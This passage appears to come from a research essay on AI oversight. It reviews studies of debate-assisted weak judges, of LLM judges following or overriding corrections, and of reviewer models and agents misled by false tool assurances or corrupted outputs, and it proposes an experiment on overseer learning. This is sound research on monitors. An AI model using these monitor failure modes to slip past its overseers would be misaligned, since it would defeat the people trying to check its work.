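*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain when contradiction is useful. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Judges did better with the critic than under consultancy in three of five model pairings. In those three, they accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often.

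In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing right and wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges checked less on their own once a critic had objected, treating the objection as testimony to summarize. Five pairings can't establish a general rule, but the result suggests giving an overseer objections it can test, such as an input that makes a program fail. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough.

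### Whether the findings carry over to overseers

The main reason to expect overseers to behave like judges is that firm beliefs can conflict with outside information in any task. Lee et al. found overrides mostly where a judge's stored knowledge was strong. An overseer will also have strong beliefs about what dangerous code looks like or what users usually want. He et al. found the most entrenchment on contested opinions, where outcomes are hardest to check. Many questions about what people want are also contested and hard to check.

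Other results are evidence against a general tendency to ignore correction. GPT-5 nearly always followed the swapped references, and judges in Shah and colleagues' study accepted an incomplete record over the texts in front of them. Shah and colleagues also cite two studies closer to oversight. Liu and Gao (2026) found that models reviewing code caught fewer faults after false assurances from an analysis tool. Yang and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents adopted corrupted outputs from every tool tested more than a third of the time.

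Judges and overseers also have different tasks. A judge using the SimpleQA prompt must return one letter, while an overseer may be able to look something up, ask the operator or pass the case to a person. Most judges also start each case with a fresh prompt, so they can't gradually lose trust in a source. The loop in the Beta example requires a system that carries its assessment of a source from one case to the next, through stored notes, a long conversation or further training.

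GPT-4o's overrides are therefore weak evidence that a newer overseer would ignore corrections. But GPT-5's compliance doesn't show that it would learn from them. As the test required, it followed references that it had identified as wrong, and an overseer that did this would accept false corrections as readily as true ones. The findings seem to give more reason to worry that overseers will trust corrections too much or too little than that they will be stubborn.

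No published study appears to have tested an overseer on a long series of corrections with independently checked outcomes. Researchers could do this by giving an overseer two sources, one that often contradicts it and is usually right, and one that usually agrees with it and repeats its mistakes. They would reveal the outcomes of some cases and then see which source the overseer relied on in new ones. An overseer that learns from outcomes should come to rely on the source that contradicts it, while one that judges sources by whether they agree with it would rely on the source that repeats its mistakes.
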